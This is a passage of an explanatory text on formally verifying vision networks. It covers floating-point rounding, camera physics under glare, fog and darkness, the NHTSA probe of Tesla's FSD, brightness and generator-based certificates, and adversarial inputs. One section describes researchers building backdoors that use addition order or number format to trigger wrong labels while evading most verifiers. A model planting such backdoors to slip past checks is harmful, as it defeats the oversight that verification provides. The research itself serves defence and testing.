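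The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty, because units that stay in one mode need no splitting. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as either transformer, yet α,β-CROWN settled all 18 VGG-16 problems. Some of these problems change all 150,528 values of the image, but others change only one pixel, which affects just 576 of the roughly 3.2 million units in the first layer. A verifier can therefore succeed on a very large network mainly because the perturbation set is small.

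The indoor-camera problems start from a physical change, such as a forward movement of about 0.00001 metres or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers that distance in less than a microsecond. The designers computed the range of each pixel's value during the movement and let each pixel vary independently within its range. This set contains every view from the moving camera, so a proof covers the real movement. But the set also contains images that no camera would record, in which one pixel comes from the start of the movement and its neighbour from the end. The five counterexamples may be such images. Covering larger movements, or changes of light, requires a better description of how the pixels change together.

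The traffic-sign networks use mostly weights of +1 and −1 to save memory and energy. Two of the three classified more than 95 per cent of the German test signs correctly, and the third about 82 per cent. α,β-CROWN proved robustness in none of the 45 problems and found counterexamples in 43. Nine of the problems allow a change of only one grey level. Since only two problems remained open, at least seven of those nine had a counterexample. A better verifier would not help in these cases, because the networks are not robust there.

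### The proved network and the running network

A proof about exact real numbers may also fail to hold for the network in the car, because the car's chip rounds most results. It uses floating-point numbers, which consist of a limited number of digits multiplied by a power of two. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 is 2²⁴ + 2. The chip therefore rounds 2²⁴ + 1 back to 2²⁴, which gives

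(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

(2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1

Both sums are 1 with exact numbers and in the 64-bit format, which has room for more digits. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms and on the number format. A unit in an image network may add hundreds or thousands of products, and processors often divide such a sum among many parallel calculations. The order of addition can change with the processor, the software library or the number of images processed at once, and on some systems it varies from one run to the next.

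Careful verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations. They round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, so that the range is sure to contain the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that this is not enough to contain the result of the running network. A sum with four terms illustrates the theorem:

1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴

A verifier that adds 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right gets 2, then 2²⁴ + 2, then 2. The 32-bit format can represent all of these numbers, so no rounding occurs and the computed range is exactly [2, 2]. If the chip starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately, rounding removes each one and the result is 0. The verifier's range is correct for the exact sum but excludes the chip's result. By the theorem, such a sum exists for every fixed rounding rule of the standard floating-point formats, as long as the chip may add the terms in any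 order.

A verifier could bound the chip's result if it had the orders of addition that give the lowest and highest totals. The paper shows that sorting the terms from largest to smallest does not always give the lowest total, and neither does sorting them by absolute value. It conjectures that finding these extreme orders is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

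To test existing verifiers, the researchers built backdoors, hidden functions that an attacker plants in a network. They started with a network that recognises handwritten digits and added units that compute sums like the ones above. The results depend on the number format or the order of addition, so the backdoor can use them to trigger wrong labels in some environments. One backdoored network got 98.11 per cent of the test digits right with 64-bit numbers and 0.11 per cent with 32-bit numbers. Another got 0.11 per cent right when a graphics processor handled one image at a time, and 98.11 per cent when the same processor and software handled ten at a time.

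The researchers then ran ten verifier set-ups on the first 100 test images. All ten detected the easiest order-based backdoor, and four detected a harder one. None detected the hardest, or the one that depended on the number format. The number-format backdoor did work, but the hardest order-based one did not go off in any of the eight environments in which the researchers ran it, so it shows a gap in the proofs rather than a working attack.

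In the 2025 contest, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, a discrepancy that nobody had planted and that the organisers had not seen in earlier years. This can happen when an altered image makes two scores almost equal, so that a difference in the last digit decides which is higher. The organisers therefore scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 0.000001. With the tolerance, two of PyRAT's 97 proofs on the indoor-camera problems counted as wrong. The tolerance had a larger effect on the 50 problems whose properties are all false by design. NeuralSAT had declared 12 of them proved, and another tool, CORA, had declared 18. Both tools gained points for these answers under strict scoring but were penalised under tolerant scoring. Rounding may not explain every wrong answer, since verifiers can also contain ordinary programming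 errors. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to supply proofs that a separate program can check.

For an honestly trained network, ordinary rounding errors are usually far smaller than in the backdoors, because such a network has no reason to add and subtract numbers as large as 2²⁴. A verifier can also allow for them. A textbook result limits the rounding error of a sum of n numbers, whatever their order, to roughly

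(n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ × (sum of their absolute values)

in the 32-bit format. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, the limit is about 0.0006. Widening every range by this amount would cover all orders without a search for the worst one. For the four-term sum above, the limit is about 6, so the widened range would include the chip's answer of 0. But the wider ranges make the bounds looser at every layer, and a proof with a small margin may no longer succeed.

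Another remedy is to fix the order of addition, the number format and the rounding rule on the chip, and to have the verifier follow the same steps. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval analysis is then sound for the network as it runs on the chip. Developers would have to give up optimisations that reorder sums, and repeat the proof whenever a new chip or software library changes the calculation.

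In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of addition doesn't affect the result. Every number is stored as a whole number of equal steps, such as 1/256. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in memory, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in any order. Rounding still occurs when the chip multiplies two numbers and returns the product to the same step size, but the error has a known limit that a verifier can include in its ranges. The paper mentions fixed-point arithmetic as a promising route to proofs that hold in practice. The verifier would have to analyse the fixed-point network itself, since rounding the weights to whole steps can change how the network labels some images. The designer would also have to choose steps small enough to preserve accuracy and show that no sum can grow too large for the chip to store.

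## How does a change of light make a vision model fail?

A change of light can make a vision model fail in two ways. Sometimes the camera doesn't record the difference between a street with a pedestrian and an empty one, so no model can recover it. At other times the camera records the difference, but the model misses it because its training did not prepare it for that light. Better training can correct only the second kind of failure.

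### What a pixel measures

A camera measures how much light reaches each pixel. For a surface that emits no light of its own, the number of photons (particles of light) that a pixel collects is roughly

N = k × E × R × t

where E is the illumination falling on the surface, R is its reflectance (the share of the light it reflects), t is the exposure time, and k depends on the lens and sensor. Reflectance helps to identify an object because it stays the same when the sun goes in, but the pixel records only the product. Full sun gives about 100,000 lux, the usual unit of illumination, and deep shade perhaps 5,000. A black coat that reflects 5 per cent of full sun therefore sends out more light than white paper that reflects 80 per cent of the light in the shade. A single pixel can't show which is which, so the network has to compare it with its surroundings.

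The camera itself corrects for some changes in light. If a cloud halves the light on the whole street, doubling the exposure time gives nearly the same picture. This works less well when a sunlit road leads into a dark tunnel, because an exposure that suits the road is wrong for the tunnel. Long exposures also blur moving objects, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 46 centimetres in a thirtieth of a second.

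The electronics then amplify the signal, limit it to the range 0 to 1, and round it to one of 256 grey levels. Most cameras also apply a curve that brightens dark tones. With a typical curve, halving the light without correcting the exposure lowers a pixel value from 0.8 to about 0.58, a drop of about 55 grey levels. The largest change in the verification contest's traffic-sign problems was 15 grey levels.

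### Too few photons

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average varies by about √N from one picture to the next. Its signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

N / √N = √N

With 10,000 photons the signal-to-noise ratio is 100, and with 25 it is only 5. Amplifying the signal brightens the picture but multiplies the noise by the same factor. The electronics add their own noise, and if that is equivalent to five photons, the ratio at 25 photons drops to about 3.5.

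Suppose a pixel showing the road collects 10,000 photons by day, and one showing a dark coat collects 7,200. The difference of 2,800 is about 21 times the random variation in it, which is √(10,000 + 7,200), or 131. At night the same surfaces might yield 25 and 18 photons. The difference of 7 is then about the same as the random variation, 6.6, so it is hard to tell from one pixel whether it shows the road or the coat.

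A difference in brightness is easier to detect when it is added up over many pixels. If the pedestrian covers 100 pixels, the total difference is 700 photons and the variation is about 66, so she is easy to detect. At four times the distance she covers only about six pixels, and the difference is less than three times the variation. As the light fades, distant and small objects therefore become undetectable first.

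### Glare, fog and dust

Too much light also destroys information. If a pixel can register at most 10,000 photons, it records the same value for 12,000 as for 30,000. Glare from a low sun can therefore turn a person and the road behind her into one white patch. A shorter exposure prevents this but leaves the shaded parts of the scene with too few photons. Car makers use sensors that combine several exposures, many of which can record a brightness range of about a million to one. The sun's disc is roughly ten million times as bright as a shaded road, so these sensors still cannot capture detail in both at once.

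Saturation can also remove colour. In a long night-time exposure, a red traffic light may send the red, green and blue pixels 12, 3 and 2 times as much light as they can measure. All three then record their maximum value of 1, so the light looks white. A network could still use the position of the lit lamp if it has learned to do so.

Glare can hide objects even when no pixel is saturated, because the lens and windscreen scatter some of the sunlight across the image. For example, if a camera collects 100 photons per pixel from the road and 60 from a coat, the difference is about three times the random variation. If scattered light adds 1,000 photons to both, the counts become 1,100 and 1,060. Software can subtract the extra 1,000 but not the random variation they add, which is now larger than the 40-photon difference between the road and the coat.

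Fog adds scattered light too, and it also weakens the light from the object. A standard model is

brightness = J × T + A × (1 − T), with T = e^(−3d/V)

where J is the object's brightness without fog, A is the brightness of the fog itself, d is the distance, and V is the visibility, the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains. With a visibility of 100 metres, a brightness difference of 0.3 between a coat and the road shrinks to about 0.067 at 50 metres, or 17 grey levels. At 150 metres it is 0.0033, which is less than one grey level, so rounding may give both the same value (this calculation ignores the camera's brightening curve). Dust behaves similarly, but a car can enter a cloud of it within seconds.

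### Shadows, coloured lamps and flicker

Shadows usually hide less than glare does, but they change the patterns in an image. The edge of a shadow can look like the edge of an object, and a shadow across a pedestrian splits her into a bright half and a dark half. Her outline is usually still in the image, so a network that has learned to ignore the shadow can use it.

Coloured light can remove the colour difference between two objects. Low-pressure sodium street lamps, which are now rare, emit almost all their light at a single wavelength. Under these lamps, the proportions of red, green and blue in a pixel depend only on the lamp and the sensor, so a red coat and a green one can differ only in recorded brightness.

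Flicker can make a working traffic light look unlit to a camera. A light-emitting diode (LED) running on 50-hertz mains power may switch on and off 100 times a second. If it is dark for half of each ten-millisecond cycle and the camera exposes for 0.2 milliseconds in bright sun, an exposure has about a 48 per cent chance of falling entirely within the dark half. A camera taking 25 frames a second captures the lamp at the same point in its cycle every time, so a red light could look unlit in frame after frame. An exposure of ten milliseconds would always include some of the lamp's light, but it would let in 50 times as much light overall and could saturate the rest of the picture.

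### When two scenes give the same image

Let w₁ be a scene with a pedestrian, w₂ the same scene without her, C the camera and f any function from images to labels. If the camera produces the same pixels for both scenes, then

C(w₁) = C(w₂) ⇒ f(C(w₁)) = f(C(w₂))

If a street with a pedestrian and an empty street produce the same pixels, a function that receives only those pixels gives both scenes the same label, so it is wrong about one of them. This is true whatever the network's size or training, so it holds for every future model that receives only those pixels. A designer can still choose which mistake the model makes. A car that treats every such image as dangerous will brake for the pedestrian, but also for the empty street.

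Because of noise, two scenes rarely produce exactly the same pixels. Each scene instead produces a range of possible images, some of which the other could have produced too. If both scenes are equally likely, the lowest error rate that any model can achieve is

½ × (1 − D)

where D is the total variation distance, a measure of how far the two sets of probabilities differ. It is 1 if the scenes never produce the same image and 0 if they produce every image equally often. For the single night-time pixel above, the best rule is to answer "road" if it counts at least 22 photons and "coat" otherwise. That rule is wrong about 22 per cent of the time, and no network can do better from that pixel alone.

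The way around this limit is to change the input. A camera can capture new photons in another frame, and headlights can add light. Car radar uses waves about four millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog with little loss. Radar could detect a car that a camera can't distinguish from the fog.

### When the image still holds the answer

If people can reliably identify an object from the same pixels, the image contains enough information to recognise it, and a network that misses it does so because of what it learned. The information may still be there when people can't identify the object, because a computer may be able to combine differences across many pixels that are too faint for a person to see.

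For the driving dataset *ACDC* (2021), Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool collected 4,006 street images taken in fog, rain, snow or at night, each with a matching picture of the same place in normal conditions. Annotators labelled the images pixel by pixel and marked the regions whose content was uncertain. A mistake outside those regions is good evidence that the failure comes from what the model learned rather than from information missing in the image.

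*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the best-known early test of image classifiers on altered photographs. The test alters 50,000 photographs in 15 ways, including noise, fog and added brightness, at five levels of severity. ResNet-50, a standard network at the time, mislabelled about 24 per cent of the original photographs. Averaged over the five levels, it mislabelled about 32 per cent of the brightened ones, 54 per cent of the foggy ones and 73 per cent of those with simulated photon noise. At the most severe noise level, a fully white pixel collects only three photons on average, so some of those errors may be unavoidable. People can usually still recognise objects in the brightened photographs, so most of the extra errors on those probably come from what the network learned.

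Newer and larger networks do better on altered photographs. The usual ImageNet-C score gives a network's errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, a network from 2012, so lower is better. ResNet-50 scores 76.7. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (Liu, Mao et al., 2022) reports 53.2 for a network with 29 million parameters and 46.8 for one about three times as large, trained on the same photographs. A network with 350 million parameters, which also learned from far more photographs and used larger images, scored 38.8. Its score and its error rate on unaltered photographs were both about half of ResNet-50's. The gap between error rates on altered and unaltered photographs has narrowed in percentage points, but bad conditions still multiply errors by about as much as before.

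High scores in the dark can also be misleading when a model answers questions in words. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, tested 12 models that process text and images on 20,498 questions about driving scenes. They used clear images, images altered by darkness, fog or other faults, and no images at all. The models often gave plausible answers even without an image, apparently by relying on the wording of the question and on what streets usually look like. A model that does this may keep its score in the dark even if it sees the street poorly. *EgoNight* (2025) compared first-person videos of matching scenes by day and night, and found that leading multimodal models answered questions about the night videos substantially less well.

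Cars show a similar weakness, although many combine cameras with radar. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, reported in 2022 that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 27 per cent fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without it, but it found no reduction on unlit roads at night. In a 2025 test, the institute drove three car models towards a dummy crossing a dark or dimly lit road. A Mazda hit the dummy in 88 per cent of runs and a Honda in 84 per cent, but a Subaru that relied on two cameras hit it only once. Darkness alone therefore did not make the other cars' failures inevitable.

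### Tesla's crashes in poor visibility

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, is investigating how Tesla's camera-based driver assistance behaves in glare, fog and dust. The system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), steers and brakes but requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021. In private messages quoted in Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Elon Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone. But he said that no such radar existed at the time, which Electrek's editor disputed, and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal. A car in thick fog may need information that its cameras can't provide, even if Musk was right about ordinary radar in clear weather.

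The US regulator NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 to examine whether Tesla's FSD could detect poor visibility and respond to it appropriately. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. One of the cars killed a pedestrian, and another crash involved a reported injury.

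On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded its investigation of FSD to an engineering analysis, which a Reuters report in Malay Mail describes as a required step before the regulator can seek a recall. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related. The investigation now focuses on FSD's degradation detector, the software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver.

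The regulator, NHTSA, reports that in the crashes it has reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. According to NHTSA, Tesla's own responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA has not found that the vehicles have a safety defect. It says that the data "raise concerns", and its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, still refers to an "alleged defect".

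Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. It told the regulator that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed in the cars. A second *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, says that Tesla claimed in April 2025 to have eliminated the effect of glare through "direct photon-counting". If this means the network receives the sensor's raw counts, it could preserve detail that later processing removes, but it couldn't restore detail in a pixel that had already saturated. Tesla also said limits in its data prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the regulator believes this may have led to under-reporting. Much of Tesla's side is not public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential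 Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for one entire response, and Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) concerns data on eight incidents.

In the 24 requests in its July letter, the regulator asks how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and how long it takes to recognise poor visibility and alert the driver. It also asks why Tesla changed a "degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, but Electrek suspects that they show radar detecting things that cameras miss. The regulator also lists 15 statements by Tesla and Musk, including Musk's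 claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each is accurate.

The degradation detector can recognise thick fog in an image even when the software that detects cars cannot tell whether there is a car ahead. Its task is harder when glare covers only part of the frame, or when haze hides a distant car but leaves the nearby road looking clear. If it warns too readily, drivers may start to ignore it. The regulator has asked Tesla how many correct warnings, false alarms and misses the detector produced, and about any trade-offs Tesla found when it reduced false braking in poor visibility.

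The public documents don't show whether the cameras failed to record the vehicles ahead or the network missed them. The regulator has asked for video and other records from each crash, which could help settle this. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the requests, including those about the individual crashes, photon-counting and "Radar Saves Us", from 12 August to 23 September. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, written after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists no recall or other outcome of the investigation.

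## How much lighting change can a verifier cover?

If a cloud halves the light and the camera does not correct the exposure, a bright pixel can fall by about 55 grey levels. A certificate that lets every pixel change independently usually covers only a few grey levels, so it cannot cover this change. But the cloud changes all the pixels together. If a formula describes how they change, a verifier only has to consider the one or two unknown numbers in the formula. It can then cover much larger changes, but only those that fit the formula.

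### One unknown instead of a thousand

The two most common formulas describe brightness and contrast:

brightness: x′ = x + b, with b between −β and β

contrast: x′ = μ + c(x − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ

The brightness formula adds the same number b to every pixel. The contrast formula multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey value μ by c. With μ = 0.3 and c = 0.5, a pixel at 0.9 falls to 0.6 and one at 0.1 rises to 0.2, so the picture looks flatter.

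Both formulas match real changes of light in simple cases, at least before the camera applies its brightening curve. When a windscreen scatters sunlight evenly over the image, it adds about the same amount to every pixel, as b does. A cloud multiplies every pixel by the same factor, which is the contrast formula with μ = 0. Fog also fits the contrast formula if everything in view is equally far away, with μ as the brightness of the fog and c as the share of the objects' light that gets through.

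A standard verifier takes a network and a range for each of its inputs. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, put the brightness and contrast formulas into this form by adding a layer in front of the network. For brightness, the layer holds the original pixels fixed and adds one extra input, b, to each of them with a weight of 1. For contrast, the only input is c, and the layer computes pixel i from it with the weight xᵢ − μ and the bias μ. For a grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, the verifier then has one unknown instead of 1,024.

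This makes the search much smaller. As b rises, the sum in each first-layer unit changes along a straight line, so each unit switches between its two modes at most once. A first layer of 50 units can therefore have at most 51 combinations of modes, compared with up to 2⁵⁰ when all the pixels vary freely. Later layers can add many more combinations, but splitting also works better because halving the range of b halves the possible change in every pixel.

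A brightness shift is also easier for the network itself to handle than independent changes to each pixel. Suppose a unit detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. A brightness shift changes both pixels equally and cancels out, whereas independent changes of up to 0.1 can alter the result by 0.2. Verification papers call such independent changes "noise", although they include the worst pattern an attacker could choose. Noise of up to 0.1 also includes every brightness shift of up to 0.1, so a network that withstands the noise also withstands the shift.

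### A runway classifier at Airbus

Elboher and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and Airbus tested a prototype network for spotting objects while an aircraft taxis. They took images of 224 by 224 pixels, each centred on one object, from video that Airbus had collected from 400 flights over two years, and reduced them to 32 by 32. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and classifies each image as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or no object. It got 1,145 of 1,342 test images right (85.3 per cent), and the researchers tried to prove robustness only for those.

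The verifier, Marabou, had up to 6.25 hours for each query and 80 hours for each image. The analysis of brightness and noise ran out of time on 48 images, so the results for those two changes cover the other 1,097.

| Largest change | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Share proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 | 97.8% |
| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 | 87.3% |
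| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 96.3% |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 | 73.3% |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 | 21.0% |
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 | 21.4% |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 | 1.3% |

A limit of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels. At that limit, the verifier found counterexamples for 829 images under noise but only 24 under brightness. Noise was bound to do at least as badly, but the gap did not have to be this large. Successful proofs at this limit also took longer for noise, averaging about 31 minutes, compared with about 80 seconds for brightness.

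The added layer can combine a brightness shift with noise, meaning small variations in the original pixels. With noise of up to 0.05, the number of proofs fell from 235 with no brightness shift to 69 with shifts of up to 0.4. Contrast and noise are harder to combine, because the verifier would have to multiply one unknown by another. The researchers avoided about 60 per cent of the queries by reusing results, since a proof at one limit also holds at every smaller limit and a counterexample at one limit also counts at every larger one.

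The brightness formula has no ceiling, so a large shift of 0.5 takes a pixel from 0.8 to 1.3. A camera would record 1 and lose any detail above it, and the proof does not cover the resulting image. At γ = 0.9, c can fall to 0.1, which leaves a tenth of the original contrast. At c = 0 every image would be the same grey square, so some of the 901 counterexamples may be images that a person would also find hard to recognise.

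### Colours and boxes

An earlier method already included the ceiling. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, wrote brightness and contrast together as

x′ = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), with z = c·x + b

The clipping function returns 0 if z is negative, 1 if z is above 1, and z itself in between. The tool Semantify-NN describes changes of hue, saturation and lightness in a similar way. For instance, as the hue moves around the colour wheel, the red, green and blue values rise and fall along straight lines, which a few ReLU units can reproduce exactly.

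On handwritten digits, small photographs and road signs, this method certified colour changes roughly 100 to 1,000 times as large as those certified by a cruder approach, which lets each pixel vary independently as far as the colour change could take it. Splitting the parameter's range made the certified changes a further two to four times as large.

Even with only one unknown, testing many values can leave gaps. Mohapatra and colleagues point out that a million evenly spaced rotations between 0 and 90 degrees still miss the angles between 30 and 30.00009 degrees. Brightness in stored images is an exception if every pixel shifts by the same whole number of grey levels, because 51 images then cover all shifts of up to 25 levels in either direction. In a real change of light, however, the camera also rounds each pixel slightly differently. If each of 1,024 pixels can end up at either of two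 neighbouring levels, there are far too many possible images to test.

Verifying a detector takes an extra step, because a change in lighting can move the box it draws. Cohen and colleagues first compute a range for each of the box's four coordinates, then find the smallest overlap with the true box that those ranges allow. The overlap never grows when a coordinate moves away from its true value, whatever the other three are. The smallest overlap therefore occurs when each coordinate is at one end of its range, which leaves at most 16 boxes to compare.

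They tried this on 40 synthetic images of the approach to Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather. Their best method proved that the box stayed good enough in 94.4 per cent of cases for brightness changes of up to 0.004, about one grey level, and in 66.7 per cent for changes of up to 0.008. These changes are far smaller than the 0.5 in the taxiing study, but the two studies are hard to compare. The runway images have 196,608 values each, the network has to return positions instead of one of four labels, and the verifier used quick bounds without splitting. Many of the failed proofs may be due to loose bounds rather than the network.

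In one design for a landing system, a second network finds the corners of the runway inside the box. When Cohen and colleagues combined their results with published ones for such a network, the brightness change for which every proof succeeded fell from 0.002 to 0.00005, about a hundredth of a grey level.

### When the camera moves

The same approach can cover camera movement, although the formula is more complicated. As a camera turns past a road sign, a single pixel may go from black to white to grey. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) calculate how each pixel depends on the camera's position and angle. A homography is the mapping between two views of a flat surface, such as a road sign or a runway.

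For each pixel, the method samples the value at several angles and fits straight lines above and below the samples. The true curve could still cross a line between two samples, so the method calculates how fast the pixel's value can change and moves the lines outwards until no crossing is possible. The verifier receives these lines, which bound every pixel's value as a function of the same angle.

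The researchers tested networks from the verification contest on 100 images from each of three sets. For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, they proved robustness for 25 per cent of the handwritten digits, 7 per cent of the small photographs and none of the road signs. For the digits, the share fell from 76 per cent at 1 degree to zero at 10. For a classifier for telling a pilot whether the runway is visible, they certified 16 per cent of its test images for movements of 10 centimetres and 1 per cent for rotations of 1 degree, though nobody had trained that network to be robust.

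These angles are thousands of times larger than the 0.00025 degrees in the contest's indoor-camera problems, which let each pixel vary independently. But if the camera changes position as well as angle, the formula requires a flat surface with nothing in front of it, so it suits a road sign better than a child stepping out from behind a van.

### What the formulas leave out

Durand and colleagues describe lens flare and snow as more complex than the camera movements they can cover, and several common changes of light are difficult for similar reasons. A shadow, for example, darkens only part of the image. If it lowers half the pixels by 0.2 and leaves the rest unchanged, no single value of b can reproduce it. To cover this shadow, a noise certificate would have to allow ε = 0.2, and at that limit Marabou found counterexamples for 1,087 of the 1,097 runway images.

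A designer who knew the outline of the shadow could write

x′ᵢ = xᵢ(1 − s·mᵢ)

where mᵢ is 1 inside the shadow and 0 outside, and s is its depth. This has one unknown, so a verifier could treat it much like brightness. But the outline depends on the height of the sun and on every tree, building and vehicle in its path. As a sharp shadow edge crosses a pixel, the pixel's value also jumps, which defeats a method that relies on a limit to how fast values change.

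Glare makes it hard even to define what the verifier should prove. A formula that caps pixel values can represent saturated pixels, but the requirement would have to cover glare only up to the point where it hides a pedestrian, and that point depends on where she is standing and what is behind her.

Noise at night has no firm upper limit. If a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 collects 25 photons, its random variation is about 0.1, and the largest deviation among 1,024 such pixels will usually be around 0.3. A certificate that allowed a deviation of 0.3 in every pixel would also have to cover adversarial patterns that random noise would almost never produce. Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that their classifier withstands changes in brightness and contrast better than noise, because outdoor conditions are so unpredictable. But they also list low light as a source of noise, so this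 result is less reassuring at night.

A moving light, such as the headlight of an oncoming car, brightens each surface by an amount that depends on the surface's distance, angle and material. A formula that starts from the pixels of one image lacks these quantities. It also lacks the distances that determine how much fog fades each object.

Robustness to artificial changes also doesn't reliably carry over to real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that methods which protected the classifiers of the time against artificial changes brought little or no consistent improvement on real data. The study measured accuracy and did not attempt proofs, and vision models have improved since, but its findings are a reason not to treat a certificate for x + b as evidence that a model will recognise things at dusk.

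### A generator in place of the formula

Where nobody can write the formula, a neural network can learn one from examples. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) use a generator G, a network that takes an image x and a short list of numbers z and returns an altered version of the image. Different values of z might give different amounts of fog. In simplified form, the property to prove is

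for all z with ‖z‖ ≤ δ: label(G(x, z)) = label(x)

Here δ limits how far z can vary. Since the generator and the classifier are both networks, the researchers join them and verify the pair, with z as the unknown. They trained generators to imitate fog and brightness changes in small photographs, and changes in brightness, contrast, sharpness and size in handwritten digits. A related problem set in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) uses a generator that slants digits, a much simpler change than weather on a road.

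A generator can also help with the missing specification. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a camera on its wing. (Guy Katz led the ACAS Xu proofs.) They trained a generator to produce an image from the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two further numbers for other variation, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Joining the generator to the steering network reduced the inputs from the 128 pixels of a small 8 by 16 image to those four numbers.

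The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into small cells. For each cell, a verifier calculated the range of steering angles that the controller could choose for any generated image. From this range and the equations of motion, they worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next, and repeated the calculation from there. They proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway and approach the centre within a few seconds. The requirement is stated in metres, so nobody has to describe a runway in pixels. As with a simulator, though, the proof holds only for images that the generator can produce.

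The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images of a single 200-metre stretch of runway. The system also shifts every image to an average value of 0.5 before the controller receives it, which largely cancels out a uniform change in brightness but not a new skid mark or the shadow of a hangar.

A generator with too little variety makes a proof easier but less useful. A generator that ignored z and always returned the original image would make every correctly labelled image look robust. One of the generators that Katz, Corso and colleagues trained showed signs of producing too few kinds of image. To measure how well a generator covered the training images, they used a verifier to find the closest image it could produce to each one. This can reveal that the generator imitates the training images poorly, but not that those images left out a condition.

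Wu and colleagues cite a theorem that, if training goes well, the generator can very probably produce an image close to any real altered version. However, the verifier's proof covers only the generated images, so it may miss a real one that lies just outside that set. Allowing some noise around each generated image would close that gap, but the verifier would again have to handle thousands of independent pixels, which the generator was meant to avoid.

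Kaulen and colleagues list contest problems with larger generators, which produce images of a vehicle ahead from its distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The networks have up to 68 million parameters, but the images are at most 64 by 64 pixels, and the four numbers leave out most of what can vary in a street.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on how good the generator is. They point out, though, that when a proof fails, a person can look at the counterexample and judge whether the classifier made a mistake or the generator produced an unrealistic image. A successful proof leaves no such image, so if the generator never learned to put a low sun behind a pedestrian, the omission could go unnoticed.

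## Why do adversarial inputs persist?

An adversarial input is an image altered on purpose to make a network give a wrong answer. Most research limits the alteration to a size ε, so that a person would hardly notice it. Such an image is the same thing as a verifier's counterexample, except that an attacker finds it by searching and doesn't need to prove anything. Researchers have known about these images since 2013, and ordinary networks are still easy to fool with them.

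### Many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier is the simplest case. It adds a constant to a weighted sum of the pixel values and answers "pedestrian" if the total is positive:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

An attacker who may change each value by at most ε can lower every pixel that has a positive weight and raise every pixel that has a negative one. Each change pushes the score the same way, so it falls by

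ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

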